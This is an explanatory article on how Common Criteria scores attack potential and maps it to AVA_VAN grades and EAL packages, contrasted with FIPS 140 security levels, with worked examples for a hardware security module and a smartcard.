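# Attack potential ratings in Common Criteria and the security levels of FIPS 140

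## What the two schemes certify

Common Criteria and FIPS 140 are the two main schemes under which governments certify the security of commercial products. Common Criteria is an international standard for almost any kind of information technology, from passport chips to operating systems. FIPS 140 (Federal Information Processing Standard 140) is a US standard, also used by Canada, that covers only cryptographic modules, meaning the hardware, software or firmware that performs cryptography. In both schemes, a developer submits a product, an accredited laboratory tests it, and a separate body reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate.

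Under Common Criteria, evaluators try to break the product and estimate how much time, expertise and equipment a successful attack takes. The certificate can therefore state that the product resists attacks up to a given level of effort. FIPS 140 testers check whether the module contains the protections that the standard lists for its level. Their results describe how the module is built, and a buyer has to work out separately how much effort it would take to get past those protections.

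Common Criteria allows two styles of evaluation, which *ISO/IEC TR 22216:2022* calls attack-based and specification-based. In a specification-based evaluation, the laboratory works through checks that experts wrote in advance for one type of product, which makes it similar to FIPS 140 testing. The high ratings for chips and key-storing devices come from attack-based evaluations.

### A hardware security module under Common Criteria

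A hardware security module (HSM), for example, is a tamper-protected device that stores keys and uses them without releasing them. Its developer first decides what the laboratory should evaluate, called the target of evaluation. This may be the whole device or only part of it.

The developer then writes a security target, the document stating what the target of evaluation must protect, against whom, and under which assumptions. *Introduction to Common Criteria for developers, evaluators and certifiers* (Persson, 2024) describes it as the basis on which developer and evaluator agree the scope of the work. For the HSM, one threat might be an attacker who opens the casing to read out the keys, and one assumption might be that the device is kept in a locked room and run by trustworthy administrators. The evaluation result holds only where the assumptions hold, so if the security target assumes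 a locked room, the certificate is poor evidence that the device would resist a thief who removed it from that room.

Developers seldom write a security target from scratch. They can base it on a protection profile, which is a reusable set of requirements for one type of product. HSMs have several protection profiles, including the European standard EN 419221-5. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) lists this standard among the profiles for the two highest grades of vulnerability analysis.

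The evaluation laboratory checks the security target first, since every later step depends on it. Evaluators then review the design documents and user guidance, examine how the developer protects its development site, and test whether the security functions work as described. They also search for vulnerabilities and try to exploit them. Nearly every requirement calls for written evidence, which accounts for most of an evaluation's time and cost, according to Persson, who works for the laboratory company atsec.

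The certification body acts last. It reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate and a certification report, which the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Common Criteria* glossary defines as the document detailing the results of the evaluation. In many countries the certification body is a government agency. The European Union's new scheme, EUCC, also admits private companies, and one company may be both certification body and laboratory. The Swedish firm Combitech, for example, runs a certification centre and an evaluation laboratory (Combitech, 2026). *Combitech EUCC Services* (Staaf, 2026) lists prior approval by the Swedish Defence Materiel Administration as an extra step for the higher of the two EUCC levels. The developer usually pays for the evaluation. An entry in Combitech's *Current certifications* lists the software company OpenText as both developer and sponsor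 of an authentication product, with Combitech's own laboratory as the evaluator. The laboratory therefore has a financial reason to be lenient, and the certification body's review is the main safeguard against this.

The certificate covers one version in one configuration. *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it* (Zorz, 2026), an interview with Mariia Bakhtina of Masaryk University, stresses that the certificate does not establish whether the product is secure today. Under the EU rules, the European Commission counts a change that repairs an exploitable vulnerability as a major change, which requires re-evaluation. A customer who installs the repair at once may therefore run a version that no laboratory has yet evaluated, while a customer who waits runs the certified version with a known vulnerability. If the threat changes while the product stays the same,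 the certification body may order a reassessment, and it should withdraw the certificate if the product fails.

Buyers also have to check that the laboratory examined the properties they care about. The introduction to Part 1 of Common Criteria (2022) warns that unsuitable methods or irrelevant security properties "can result in meaningless evaluation results". It also excludes several matters from the standard, including the mathematical quality of cryptographic algorithms and administrative measures not directly related to the product's security functions.

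### Reading "EAL4 augmented with AVA_VAN.5"

Suppose the HSM's certificate reads "EAL4 augmented with AVA_VAN.5". The information about attackers is in "AVA_VAN.5", but sales material tends to quote only "EAL4".

Each of the seven evaluation assurance levels (EALs) is a package of requirements for the developer's evidence and the evaluators' work. A higher number means that the evaluators examined more material with more rigour. Part 5 of Common Criteria (2022) sets out the packages in a grid of 26 families of requirements, covering areas such as design documents, delivery procedures, configuration management and test coverage. Only one of the 26 is vulnerability analysis (AVA_VAN). Each of its five grades corresponds to an attack potential (the effort an attack needs) that the product must resist.

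| Package | Official name | Grade of vulnerability analysis | Attack potential to resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | AVA_VAN.1 | Basic |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | AVA_VAN.2 | Basic |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | AVA_VAN.2 | Basic |
| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | AVA_VAN.3 | Enhanced-basic |
| EAL5 | Semi-formally verified designed and tested | AVA_VAN.4 | Moderate |
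| EAL6 | Semi-formally verified design and tested | AVA_VAN.5 | High |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | AVA_VAN.5 | High |

The official names of the EALs describe the evaluators' work, and none mentions an attacker. A developer who moves from EAL2 to EAL3, or from EAL6 to EAL7, supplies more evidence about design and development, but evaluators test the product against the same grade of attack.

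Augmentation means adding a requirement to a package or replacing one with a stronger requirement from the same family. The standard does not recognise an EAL with a requirement removed. In the example, AVA_VAN.5 replaces the AVA_VAN.3 that EAL4 normally includes, and the other 25 rows stay the same. The HSM therefore had to withstand the same grade of attack as an EAL7 product, and a harder one than a plain EAL5 product, despite its lower EAL number.

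Developers combine EAL4 with AVA_VAN.5 for practical reasons. EAL4 is the lowest package in which evaluators examine the implementation, such as source code, and they need that access to look for the attacks that AVA_VAN.5 covers. According to Persson's summary, it is also the highest level that a developer can probably afford to retrofit to an existing product line. The developer gets strong attack testing without the semi-formal and formal design work that the upper packages require.

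A high EAL cannot substitute for a strong_AVA_VAN grade, but it still supports the grade beside it, because evaluators who know a design thoroughly have a better chance of finding its weak points.

Many public listings omit the grade. The certificate database sec-certs' *Common Criteria* shows products of 2026 only as "EAL4+" or "EAL5+", where the plus sign can stand for any augmentation. It may mean AVA_VAN.5, or it may mean ALC_FLR, a requirement about how the developer handles reported flaws, which does not raise the attack potential. For example, the OpenText product in Combitech's list has a target of EAL3 augmented with ALC_FLR.3, so its vulnerability analysis remains at AVA_VAN.2. Anyone who wants to know which attackers a "plus" certificate covers has to read the security target or the certification report.

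Even the AVA_VAN grade limits what evaluators test. According to the Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022), evaluators need not test potential vulnerabilities that would take more than the chosen grade's attack potential to exploit, and they classify these as residual vulnerabilities. A certified product may thus have weaknesses that the laboratory noticed but did not test.

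### The same device under FIPS 140

For a FIPS 140 validation, the HSM's developer first defines the cryptographic boundary, which encloses the cryptographic module. The boundary might follow the casing of the whole appliance or enclose only the circuit card inside that holds the keys. For a software module, it encloses a defined set of program files.

The validation covers nothing outside the boundary. The server that sends requests to the HSM and the application that decides who may have a document signed are both outside it. An attacker who takes over that server can have the HSM sign or decrypt whatever the server was entitled to request, even though the keys never leave the module and every protection in it works as the certificate describes.

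An accredited laboratory then tests the module. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the current edition, FIPS 140-3, in 2019 as *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules*. That edition groups the requirements into eleven areas, including interfaces, authentication, physical security, self-tests and the management of keys and other sensitive parameters. The module must also use approved algorithms, which Common Criteria does not specify. The laboratory sends its test report to the Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP), which NIST runs with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. If the CMVP accepts the report, it validates the module at one of four security levels and adds it to a public list from which federal agencies in both countries can buy. A second list, of historical modules, is for reference only, and NIST tells agencies not to base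 purchases on it.

FIPS 140 validation does not require anyone to estimate what an attack would cost, although NIST's stated purpose is to "make the cost of any attack greater than the possible payoff". NIST describes the four levels as qualitative. They rank sets of protections, and the agency that buys the module has to judge whether a given set makes an attack cost more than the module's secrets are worth. NIST acknowledges that conformance is "not sufficient to ensure that a particular module is secure" and assigns responsibility for the remaining risk to the operator and the owner of the information. In exchange, the laboratory has a simpler question to answer, because two testers will agree more readily on whether a module has a required feature than on how many weeks an expert would need to defeat it.

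### Institutions and current editions

Certificates are expensive, and developers want one to count in many countries. To make this possible, the member governments of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) accept one another's certificates. They also maintain the standard, and agencies from twelve countries, including the US, Germany, Japan and South Korea, contributed to its current version. Under the arrangement's 2014 text, however, members accept only certificates up to EAL2 or those that follow a protection profile the members developed together. This recognition does not cover the AVA_VAN.5 part of the HSM's certificate.

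European governments went further among themselves through the SOG-IS (Senior Officials Group Information Systems Security) agreement. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) cites version 3.0 of the agreement, from January 2010, and describes two technical domains widely used for certification at AVA_VAN.4 and AVA_VAN.5. One covers smart cards and similar devices, and the other, "hardware devices with security boxes", covers HSMs, payment terminals and the tachographs that record lorry drivers' hours. For each domain, the participating authorities agreed common guidance on how to rate attacks, so that a high grade would mean the same from a French laboratory as from a German one.

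That regulation also created EUCC, the EU-wide scheme that succeeds SOG-IS. EUCC has two levels, defined by the AVA_VAN grade instead of the EAL. "Substantial" corresponds to AVA_VAN.1 or 2, and "high" to AVA_VAN.3, 4 or 5. The "high" level therefore covers both products that resist enhanced-basic attacks and products that resist high attack potential. An amendment of December 2025 requires the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to publish the security target for every EUCC certificate, which makes the scope of each evaluation easier to check.

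The current edition of the criteria, CC:2022, has five parts. Its companion CEM:2022, the Common Evaluation Methodology, sets out the minimum work evaluators must do. Common Criteria's *Publications* page gives 30 June 2024 as the last date for starting an evaluation under the previous version, 3.1, though new security targets may rely on older protection profiles until the end of 2027. ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies, publish the same material as ISO/IEC 15408 and ISO/IEC 18045 and released new editions in May 2026. The changes to Part 1 listed in the foreword to ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026) are mostly revised terminology and corrections. A larger revision may follow. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3's *WG3 Liaison Statement to CCUF Nurnberg March 2026* (2026) reports that the working group, which is responsible for the standards,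 is studying whether the target of evaluation, a concept made for products on the customer's own premises, fits cloud services and AI.

FIPS 140-3 dates from March 2019 and takes its technical content from another international standard, ISO/IEC 19790:2012. The tests come from ISO/IEC 24759, and a series of NIST publications adapts both standards to the North American programme. NIST says the only major changes from FIPS 140-2 are new requirements on non-invasive attacks, in which an attacker recovers secrets without opening the module, for instance by measuring its power use.

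### Ancestry

The two schemes have treated attackers differently from the start. In 1991 France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom published joint criteria called ITSEC, which rated a product's "strength of mechanisms" as basic, medium or high according to the expertise, opportunity and resources an attacker would need to defeat them. ITSEC kept this rating separate from its assurance levels, much as AVA_VAN is separate from the EAL today. Early versions of Common Criteria, which merged ITSEC with its North American counterparts, kept the idea as a strength-of-function rating for mechanisms such as passwords. Version 3.1 dropped the separate rating in 2006 and moved the assessment into AVA_VAN. FIPS 140-1, which a working group from US government and industry developed and NIST published in 1994, started from the data and its surroundings. The group wanted levels to suit data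 from low-value administrative records to million-dollar transfers and data on which lives depend, in locations from guarded facilities to completely unprotected ones. It settled on four levels across eleven areas of requirements, and the 2001 and 2019 revisions kept that structure.

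## How Common Criteria scores an attack

Every AVA_VAN grade is based on a points system for attacks. When evaluators find a way to break a product, they estimate the time, skill, inside knowledge, access and equipment the attack needs, and assign points for each. They then compare the total with the pass mark for the grade the developer has claimed. Easy attacks get low scores, so a low score counts against the product.

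Annex B of Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022) presents the scoring system as guidance. It describes the point values as "not mathematically proven", and certification bodies may adjust them or prescribe a different method for a particular technology. European authorities use a separate table for smartcards and similar devices. The general table applies unless such a rule replaces it.

The score covers all the work of creating an attack and showing that it succeeds, including building any test equipment. If an experiment reveals only some bits of a key, the evaluators have to consider how an attacker would obtain the rest, such as by taking more measurements or trying every remaining possibility. They don't have to run the complete attack if an attacker could clearly finish it. The work should produce a script that someone else could follow to repeat the attack on another copy of the product.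 Evaluators often estimate the effort of repeating the attack without actually repeating it, so many scores depend partly on judgement.

### The five factors

Elapsed time is the total time an attacker spends on finding the weakness, developing a method and mounting the attack.

| Elapsed time | Points |
|---|---|
| Up to one day | 0 |
| Up to one week | 1 |
| Up to two weeks | 2 |
| Up to one month | 4 |
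| Up to two months | 7 |
| Up to three months | 10 |
| Up to four months | 13 |
| Up to five months | 15 |
| Up to six months | 17 |
| More than six months | 19 |

The points stop rising after six months. An attack that takes seven months and one that takes seven years both score 19.

The other four factors have named levels. "Samples" in the table are copies of the product.

| Factor | Level | Meaning | Points |
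|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Layman | No particular expertise | 0 |
| | Proficient | Familiar with the security behaviour of this type of product | 3 |
| | Expert | Familiar with the underlying algorithms, protocols and hardware, with classical attacks, and with techniques for devising new ones | 6 |
| | Multiple experts | Different steps need expert skill in different fields | 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public | Anyone can find it, for instance on the internet | 0 |
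| | Restricted | The developer shares it with other organisations under non-disclosure agreements | 3 |
| | Sensitive | Only specified teams within the developer's organisation have it | 7 |
| | Critical | Only a few individuals have it, under strict need-to-know rules | 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unnecessary or unlimited | The attacker runs no risk of detection and can easily get enough samples | 0 |
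| | Easy | The attack needs less than a day of access and fewer than ten samples | 1 |
| | Moderate | The attack needs less than a month of access and fewer than 100 samples | 4 |
| | Difficult | The attack needs at least a month of access or at least 100 samples | 10 |
| | None | The attacker cannot get enough access or enough samples | No score, because the attack is impossible |
| Equipment | Standard | Readily available, such as a protocol analyser or simple attack scripts | 0 |
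| | Specialised | Available without undue effort, such as power analysis tools or hundreds of networked PCs | 4 |
| | Bespoke | Made to order, subject to controlled distribution, or very expensive | 7 |
| | Multiple bespoke | Different steps need different types of bespoke equipment | 9 |

The window of opportunity factor measures how much access an attack needs. Long access adds points because it gives the owner more chances to notice the attack. With hardware, the number of samples often matters more than the hours of access, since a failed attempt may destroy the device.

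A rating of "none" removes an attack from consideration, even if it would otherwise be easy. Common Criteria gives the example of an attack that takes two weeks against a key that the owner changes every week. Another is an attack that will very probably destroy the device when the attacker has only one. Regular patrols can also rule out an attack if they keep the attacker from staying near the product long enough. Evaluators cannot rely on patrols if an attacker can reach the product over a network, or if they do not know where customers will install it.

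Some counting rules limit how easily the total grows. Several proficient people still count as "proficient". "Multiple experts" applies only when the fields are strictly different, such as hardware manipulation and cryptography. If an attack needs several kinds of inside knowledge, only the most closely held kind counts. Another rule raises the score by rating equipment as "bespoke" when an attack needs clearly different test benches of specialised equipment. Evaluators may also choose a value between two levels for borderline cases. For example, an attack that uses up twenty samples can get 2 or 3 points for its window of opportunity.

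Attackers can often trade one factor for another. Better equipment or a more skilled attacker may save months of work. Evaluators should consider the less expensive combination when they rate the exploitation phase, in which someone repeats a known attack. Scores can also fall without any change to the product. Once somebody distributes a convenient attack tool on the internet, a layman may be able to carry out an attack that used to need an expert.

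### From points to a verdict

The highest sum is 57. The methodology divides the possible sums into five bands, and the band of a successful attack determines which grades the product can still meet.

| Score of a successful attack | Band | Grades the product can still meet | Grades the product fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None | AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5 |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-basic | AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2 | AVA_VAN.3 to AVA_VAN.5 |
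| 14–19 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.3 | AVA_VAN.4 and AVA_VAN.5 |
| 20–24 | High | AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.4 | AVA_VAN.5 |
| 25 or more | Beyond high | AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5 | None |

The score and the band describe the attack, which is easy to confuse with the product because people also speak of a product's "high" resistance. Common Criteria gives the example of a developer who claims AVA_VAN.5 for a product that evaluators then break with a 21-point attack. Because that attack is in the high band, the product resists attackers only up to moderate attack potential, and it fails.

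Evaluators list the possible attack scenarios and score each one on paper. Where necessary, they run penetration tests to find out whether the attack succeeds. They then compare the score of every successful attack with the pass mark for the claimed grade, and the product fails if any score is below it. Unsuccessful attacks don't affect the verdict, however sophisticated they were. For example, a product that withstood fifty elaborate attacks but not a 12-point one would fail AVA_VAN.3.

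Evaluators have to consider weaknesses in combination, because one can make another easier to exploit. Several weaknesses that are each rated hard to exploit may together allow a much easier attack. The basic model doesn't account for luck, so if an attack depends on an unlikely event, evaluators may argue for a different rating from the one in the table.

Evaluators have to calculate a score for an attack idea only when they are unsure which side of the pass mark it falls on. For every vulnerability they report, however, they must record the level and the points for each of the five factors.

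### An attack near the pass mark

Suppose an evaluator extracts a key from an HSM by measuring its power use. The attack needs an expert (6 points) and an interface manual that the developer gives only to partners under a non-disclosure agreement (3). It also needs power analysis tools (4) and three weeks with the device (4). The whole attack takes two months (7). The total is 24 points, which is in the high band, so the HSM fails AVA_VAN.5.

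If the same project takes three months, elapsed time adds 10 points instead of 7, which brings the total to 27, and the HSM passes. The certification body can then issue an AVA_VAN.5 certificate even though the laboratory knows a way to extract the key.

Near the boundary, the verdict can depend on how an evaluator rounds. If a project takes nine weeks, slightly over two months, one evaluator might give it an intermediate 8 points for time, bringing the total to 25, which is a pass. Another might ignore the difference and reach 24, which is a fail.

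The pass at 27 points also depends on the manual staying restricted. If a partner leaks it online, knowledge of the product drops from 3 points to 0 and the sum returns to 24. The unchanged HSM would then fail a new evaluation at AVA_VAN.5.

### What a lone expert can do

An expert who uses only public information and an ordinary computer, and who has unlimited access to a copy of the product, earns points only for expertise and time. If the attack takes more than six months, it scores 25 points, 6 for expertise and 19 for time. That score is rated beyond high, so a product with this weakness passes AVA_VAN.5.

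For this attacker, the pass marks translate directly into time:

| Grade | The product can pass if the lone expert needs |
|---|---|
| AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2 | More than two weeks |
| AVA_VAN.3 | More than two months |
| AVA_VAN.4 | More than four months |
| AVA_VAN.5 | More than six months |

An AVA_VAN.5 certificate therefore gives no assurance that a product will withstand one competent person who buys a copy and works on it for seven months, or a well-equipped laboratory. An attack that takes several experts more than six months, with sensitive design documents and bespoke equipment, scores 41 before the evaluators add anything for access, and a product with that weakness would also pass. The "high" band ends at 24 points on a scale that runs to 57, so it does not cover the strongest attackers.

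The grade does cover less skilled attackers who spend just as long. If a proficient person can break the product after more than six months with the same resources, the attack scores 22 and the product fails AVA_VAN.5. If a layman can do it, the attack scores 19 and the product fails AVA_VAN.4 as well.

The lone expert's score of 25 includes the work of discovering the attack. Someone using the expert's finished script on another copy might need a day. The general table combines discovery and repetition in one sum, while the smartcard table scores them separately. If the expert publishes the method and a tool that a layman with unlimited access can run on an ordinary computer within a day, an evaluator scoring the published attack afresh could give it 0.

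### How hard the evaluators look

The attack with the lowest score decides the verdict only if the evaluators find it. Higher grades raise the pass mark and require a more thorough search, but moving up one grade does not always do both.

| Grade | How evaluators search | Lowest score allowed for a successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| AVA_VAN.1 | Public sources | 10 |
| AVA_VAN.2 | Public sources and an unstructured search of the design documents | 10 |
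| AVA_VAN.3 | A focused search that includes part of the implementation | 14 |
| AVA_VAN.4 | A methodical analysis of all the evidence, including the full implementation | 20 |
| AVA_VAN.5 | The same as AVA_VAN.4 | 25 |

At AVA_VAN.1, evaluators search sources such as mailing lists and security forums for known weaknesses, and test those that could apply to the product. They have the product's security target and user guidance, but the grade does not require design documents.

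AVA_VAN.2 has the same pass mark, so the entire difference is in the search. Evaluators now read the functional specification, the design and the developer's account of how the product protects itself. From these they form hypotheses about possible flaws. They rank each one by how likely it is, how much effort an attack would take and how much control it would give. Common Criteria lists five general types of attack for them to consider:

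- bypassing a protection
- tampering with the product
- attacking a mechanism directly, for instance by guessing passwords
- monitoring the product, which includes side-channel attacks
- exploiting misuse, such as a configuration error that poor guidance invites

At AVA_VAN.3, evaluators also search a selected part of the implementation, such as source code, for vulnerabilities. They follow up "areas of concern" they noticed earlier, such as an interface that meets every requirement but is so complex that errors seem likely. They then examine a representative sample of the remaining evidence. They read public sources on the technologies inside the product as well as the product itself, including conference proceedings and university research.

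From AVA_VAN.4 upward, evaluators can no longer examine only a sample of the evidence. They have to plan the analysis in advance, agree the approach with the certification body and show that it covers all the evidence. Most of the tasks for AVA_VAN.5 are the same as those for AVA_VAN.4. Evaluators search the same material in the same way, but they also have to test attacks rated at 20 to 24 points. The added assurance therefore depends heavily on whether the laboratory employs people who can mount attacks of that difficulty.

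Many products contain code or parts from other companies, which the original text of these tasks largely left out. The Common Criteria Maintenance Board's *Errata and Interpretation for CC:2022 (Release 1) and CEM:2022 (Release 1)* (2025) now directs evaluators, from AVA_VAN.2 upwards, to search public sources for third-party components and any specific products on which the evaluated product depends. These searches go out of date quickly. The Swedish Certification Body for IT Security wants evaluators to repeat the search of vulnerability databases if 30 days or more pass before the final review of the evaluation report.

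### Weaknesses that remain in a certified product

For each grade, Common Criteria states how strong an attacker would have to be to exploit the residual vulnerabilities.

| Grade | The product resists attackers with attack potential up to | Residual vulnerabilities need an attack potential of |
|---|---|---|
| AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2 | Basic | Enhanced-basic |
| AVA_VAN.3 | Enhanced-basic | Moderate |
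| AVA_VAN.4 | Moderate | High |
| AVA_VAN.5 | High | Beyond high |

The last column lists only the next band up. The Swedish Certification Body for IT Security applies the same limit, so evaluators need to report residual vulnerabilities only from the band immediately above the one the product must resist. It reasons that evaluators typically do not recognise much harder attacks as potential vulnerabilities. In an AVA_VAN.2 evaluation, they report weaknesses that take 10 to 13 points to exploit and can leave out one that takes 14. If they report none, a buyer still knows nothing about attacks in the moderate band.

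At AVA_VAN.5, the next band, "beyond high", has no upper limit. A residual vulnerability could be the lone expert's seven-month attack at 25 points, or one that would occupy a national laboratory for years. Readers with access to the evaluators' report can look at the points for each factor to tell the difference.

Evaluators can also exclude an attack because of where the product is used. Common Criteria notes that tampering may be impossible in practice if only authorised users can physically reach the product. For the HSM in its locked room, evaluators may exclude attacks that begin with an outsider opening the casing. The device can still earn AVA_VAN.5 for resisting the remaining attacks.

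### A mistake in the official example

Annex B ends with a worked example whose result does not match the annex's own tables. In the example, users log in at terminals that anyone can reach, with a pass number of four to six digits. No digit may repeat, and runs such as 7, 6, 5, 4, 3 are forbidden. In the worst case, a user picks only four digits, which gives 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 possibilities, or 5,026 without the fourteen forbidden runs.

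A terminal locks for an hour after the sixth failed attempt, but the count resets after five minutes. An attacker can therefore make five guesses every five minutes, or 60 an hour, without triggering the lock. Finding the right number takes 2,513 guesses on average, or about 42 hours.

Common Criteria assumes a layman with standard equipment, no knowledge of the product and easy access. It gives the attack a total of 1 and calls it "not rated" because it falls below basic. But under the annex's tables, 42 hours earns 1 point for time and easy access earns another, for a total of 2. "Easy" is also doubtful, since that level means less than a day of access and the attack takes 42 hours. Moderate access would bring the total to 5. The printed total is correct only if access is unlimited, which is a reasonable reading of a system with unguarded terminals. "Not rated" is wrong under any of these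 readings, because the basic band starts at 0.

The mistake does not change the verdict, since a successful attack with 1, 2 or 5 points fails every grade. With a stronger pass number, the access rating could change the verdict. If the system required six digits, there would be about 151,000 possibilities, and the average attack would take about 52 days and score 7 points for time. If the evaluators rated access as unlimited, the total would stay at 7, and the system would fail every grade. If they rated access as difficult because the attack needs more than a month at a terminal, the total would be 17, enough to pass AVA_VAN.3.

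The October 2025 errata do not change the example or the tables. In Annex B, the Common Criteria Maintenance Board corrected only cross-references. Two corrections elsewhere appear to introduce an error in the sentences on AVA_VAN.3 and AVA_VAN.4 that explain when evaluators need to calculate a score. The original sentences refer to attacks below moderate and below high, but the corrected ones have "Enhanced-Basic" in both places. The pass marks, which are in a separate sentence, stay the same.

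### Motivation and the choice of a grade

Common Criteria defines attack potential as a function of expertise, resources and motivation, but its scoring table has no points for motivation. The annex explains that "motivation" can have three meanings, none of which is easy to score.

Motivation can mean how likely an attack is. Evaluators can draw conclusions when an attacker is either determined or indifferent, but they can hardly derive a probability for anything in between. Motivation can also mean the value of what the product protects, which is subjective and depends largely on the owner. Finally, it can mean how much skill and money an attacker is willing to commit. A highly motivated attacker will probably acquire whatever the attack needs, while a capable attacker with little interest may not attempt it.

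These considerations apply before scoring starts. A developer who expects attacks has a reason to seek an evaluation, and the value of the protected assets helps determine which grade to claim. A protection profile may also state the attackers' motivation and a way to measure it. In the general table, however, an attack on an HSM gets the same score whether the device protects a test key or the root key of a national identity system.

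Whoever writes a security target chooses a grade by starting from a risk assessment, which Common Criteria leaves to others. The writer can describe the expected attackers by band or by individual factors, such as expert skill and specialised equipment. The writer can also use the points table to score each attack that the product must withstand, then choose a grade that covers the highest score.

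For the HSM, one such attack might come from a proficient intruder who prepares for a week, uses specialised equipment and public information, and has a few hours with the device. That attack scores 3 + 1 + 4 + 0 + 1 = 9, which is in the basic band. A rival company's expert might spend a month on an attack, with a restricted manual, specialised equipment and three weeks of access. That attack scores 6 + 4 + 3 + 4 + 4 = 21, which is in the high band, so the author needs AVA_VAN.5.

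ETSI's *Cyber Security (CYBER); Methods and Protocols for Security; Part 3* (2025), a European specification, repeats the EU legal definitions of the two assurance levels that EUCC uses. The "substantial" level addresses attackers with "limited skills and resources", and the "high" level addresses those with "significant skills and resources". EUCC's "high" level begins at AVA_VAN.3, where the pass mark is 14. An attack that takes an expert a month, using specialised equipment, public information and unlimited access, scores exactly 14. A product vulnerable to this attack may therefore still qualify for a "high" certificate, though many people would consider the attacker's skills and resources significant.

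Some owners expect attacks that score 25 or more, which no AVA_VAN grade covers. The security target can still claim AVA_VAN.5, but the owner has to deal with the stronger attackers by other means. Guards, short periods of access and frequent key changes can reduce the window of opportunity until it is too small for the attack.

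## Scoring attacks on chips and tamper-protected devices

European authorities have two technical domains, each with its own points table. One is for smartcards and similar devices, and the other is for hardware devices with security boxes. The smartcard table also covers passport chips, SIM chips and trusted platform modules, which hold keys inside personal computers. With both tables, evaluators score the identification and exploitation phases of an attack separately, then add the points. The HSM scores above come from the general table, but a European evaluation at AVA_VAN.4 or AVA_VAN.5 would use the security-box table.

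The smartcard rules originated under the SOG-IS agreement, in the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024). ENISA adapted them for EUCC and issued version 2 in February 2025, along with a new version of the security-box rules. The European Commission made both binding for certifications that start on or after 29 December 2025. ENISA's web page for the smartcard rules, *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2024), lists version 2 as the one that applies.

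### Finding an attack and repeating it

The general table has one entry for the time the whole attack takes, and it gives 19 points for any time over six months. Suppose a bank has issued ten million cards, and a laboratory spends seven months finding a way to extract the key from one of them. The attack gets 19 points for time whether a thief with the laboratory's instructions could repeat it on another card in an afternoon or would need another seven months. The first case is a serious problem for the bank, but few thieves would bother in the second.

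ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025) treats demonstrating an attack and repeating it using a published script as separate phases, because people who rely on smartcard certificates need to know how much effort each takes.

The identification phase covers all the work up to the first successful attack and produces a script. For a fault injection attack, the script would include where on the chip to aim the disturbance and when. In the exploitation phase, a different attacker follows the script on another copy of the product. This attacker often needs less time and skill, because the discoverer has already done the reverse engineering and found the right settings.

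The scoring method assumes that whoever discovers an attack shares everything with later attackers. ENISA calls this the worst case and notes that rival criminal organisations may keep profitable methods from one another.

Evaluators add the points for identification and exploitation because a complete attack requires both phases. The total does not show how the points are split between them, which matters to the bank. A chip can reach the AVA_VAN.5 pass mark of 31 with 24 points for identification and 7 for exploitation, or with 15 and 16. In the first case, a proficient person with standard equipment might repeat the attack within a day.

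Scores also fall as attack techniques age. The time and expertise a laboratory uses to invent a new type of attack count towards identification until a date set by the certification body and agreed across the scheme. After that date, the Joint Interpretation Library calls the attack "mature".

### The smartcard table

| Factor | Level | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under one hour | 0 | 0 |
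| | Under one day | 1 | 3 |
| | Under one week | 2 | 4 |
| | Under one month | 3 | 6 |
| | Over one month | 5 | 8 |
| | Over four months | 6 | 10 |
| Expertise | Layman | 0 | 0 |
| | Proficient | 2 | 2 |
| | Expert | 5 | 4 |
| | Multiple experts | 7 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public | 0 | 0 |
| | Restricted | 2 | 2 |
| | Sensitive | 4 | 3 |
| | Critical (need-to-know teams) | 6 | 5 |
| | Critical+ (a few individuals) | 9 | Not practical |
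| Access to the product | Under 10 samples | 0 | 0 |
| | Under 30 samples | 1 | 2 |
| | Under 100 samples | 2 | 4 |
| | Over 100 samples | 3 | 6 |
| Equipment | None | 0 | 0 |
| | Standard | 1 | 2 |
| | Specialised | 3 | 4 |
| | Bespoke | 5 | 6 |
| | Multiple bespoke | 7 | 8 |
| Open samples, or samples with known secrets | Public or not required | 0 | Does not apply |
| | Restricted | 2 | Does not apply |
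| | Sensitive | 5 | Does not apply |
| | Critical | 9 | Does not apply |

Time, samples and equipment carry more points in the exploitation column than in the identification column. This fits the purpose of the split, since an attacker has to spend the time and use up the samples again for every card.

| Score of a successful attack | The product resists attackers with attack potential up to | Grades the product can still meet |
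|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | No rating | None |
| 16–20 | Basic | AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2 |
| 21–24 | Enhanced-basic | AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.3 |
| 25–30 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.4 |
| 31 or more | High | AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5 |

The band names in this table describe the product's resistance, while those in the general table describe the attack. A product rated "moderate" in this table meets AVA_VAN.4, but an attack rated "moderate" in the general table makes a product fail AVA_VAN.4.

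### The same attack in both tables

Suppose an expert spends six weeks working out how to extract a key from a smartcard. The expert uses a manual that the developer shares only under a non-disclosure agreement, and a measuring station that costs €50,000. A proficient person with the same type of station can then repeat the attack on another card in four days.

| Factor | Identification | Exploitation |
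|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Over one month: 5 | Under one week: 4 |
| Expertise | Expert: 5 | Proficient: 2 |
| Knowledge of the product | Restricted: 2 | Already in the script: 0 |
| Access to the product | Under 10 samples: 0 | Under 10 samples: 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 3 | Specialised: 4 |
| Total | 15 | 10 |

The sum is 25. The card resists attackers with moderate attack potential and can meet AVA_VAN.4, but it is six points short of AVA_VAN.5.

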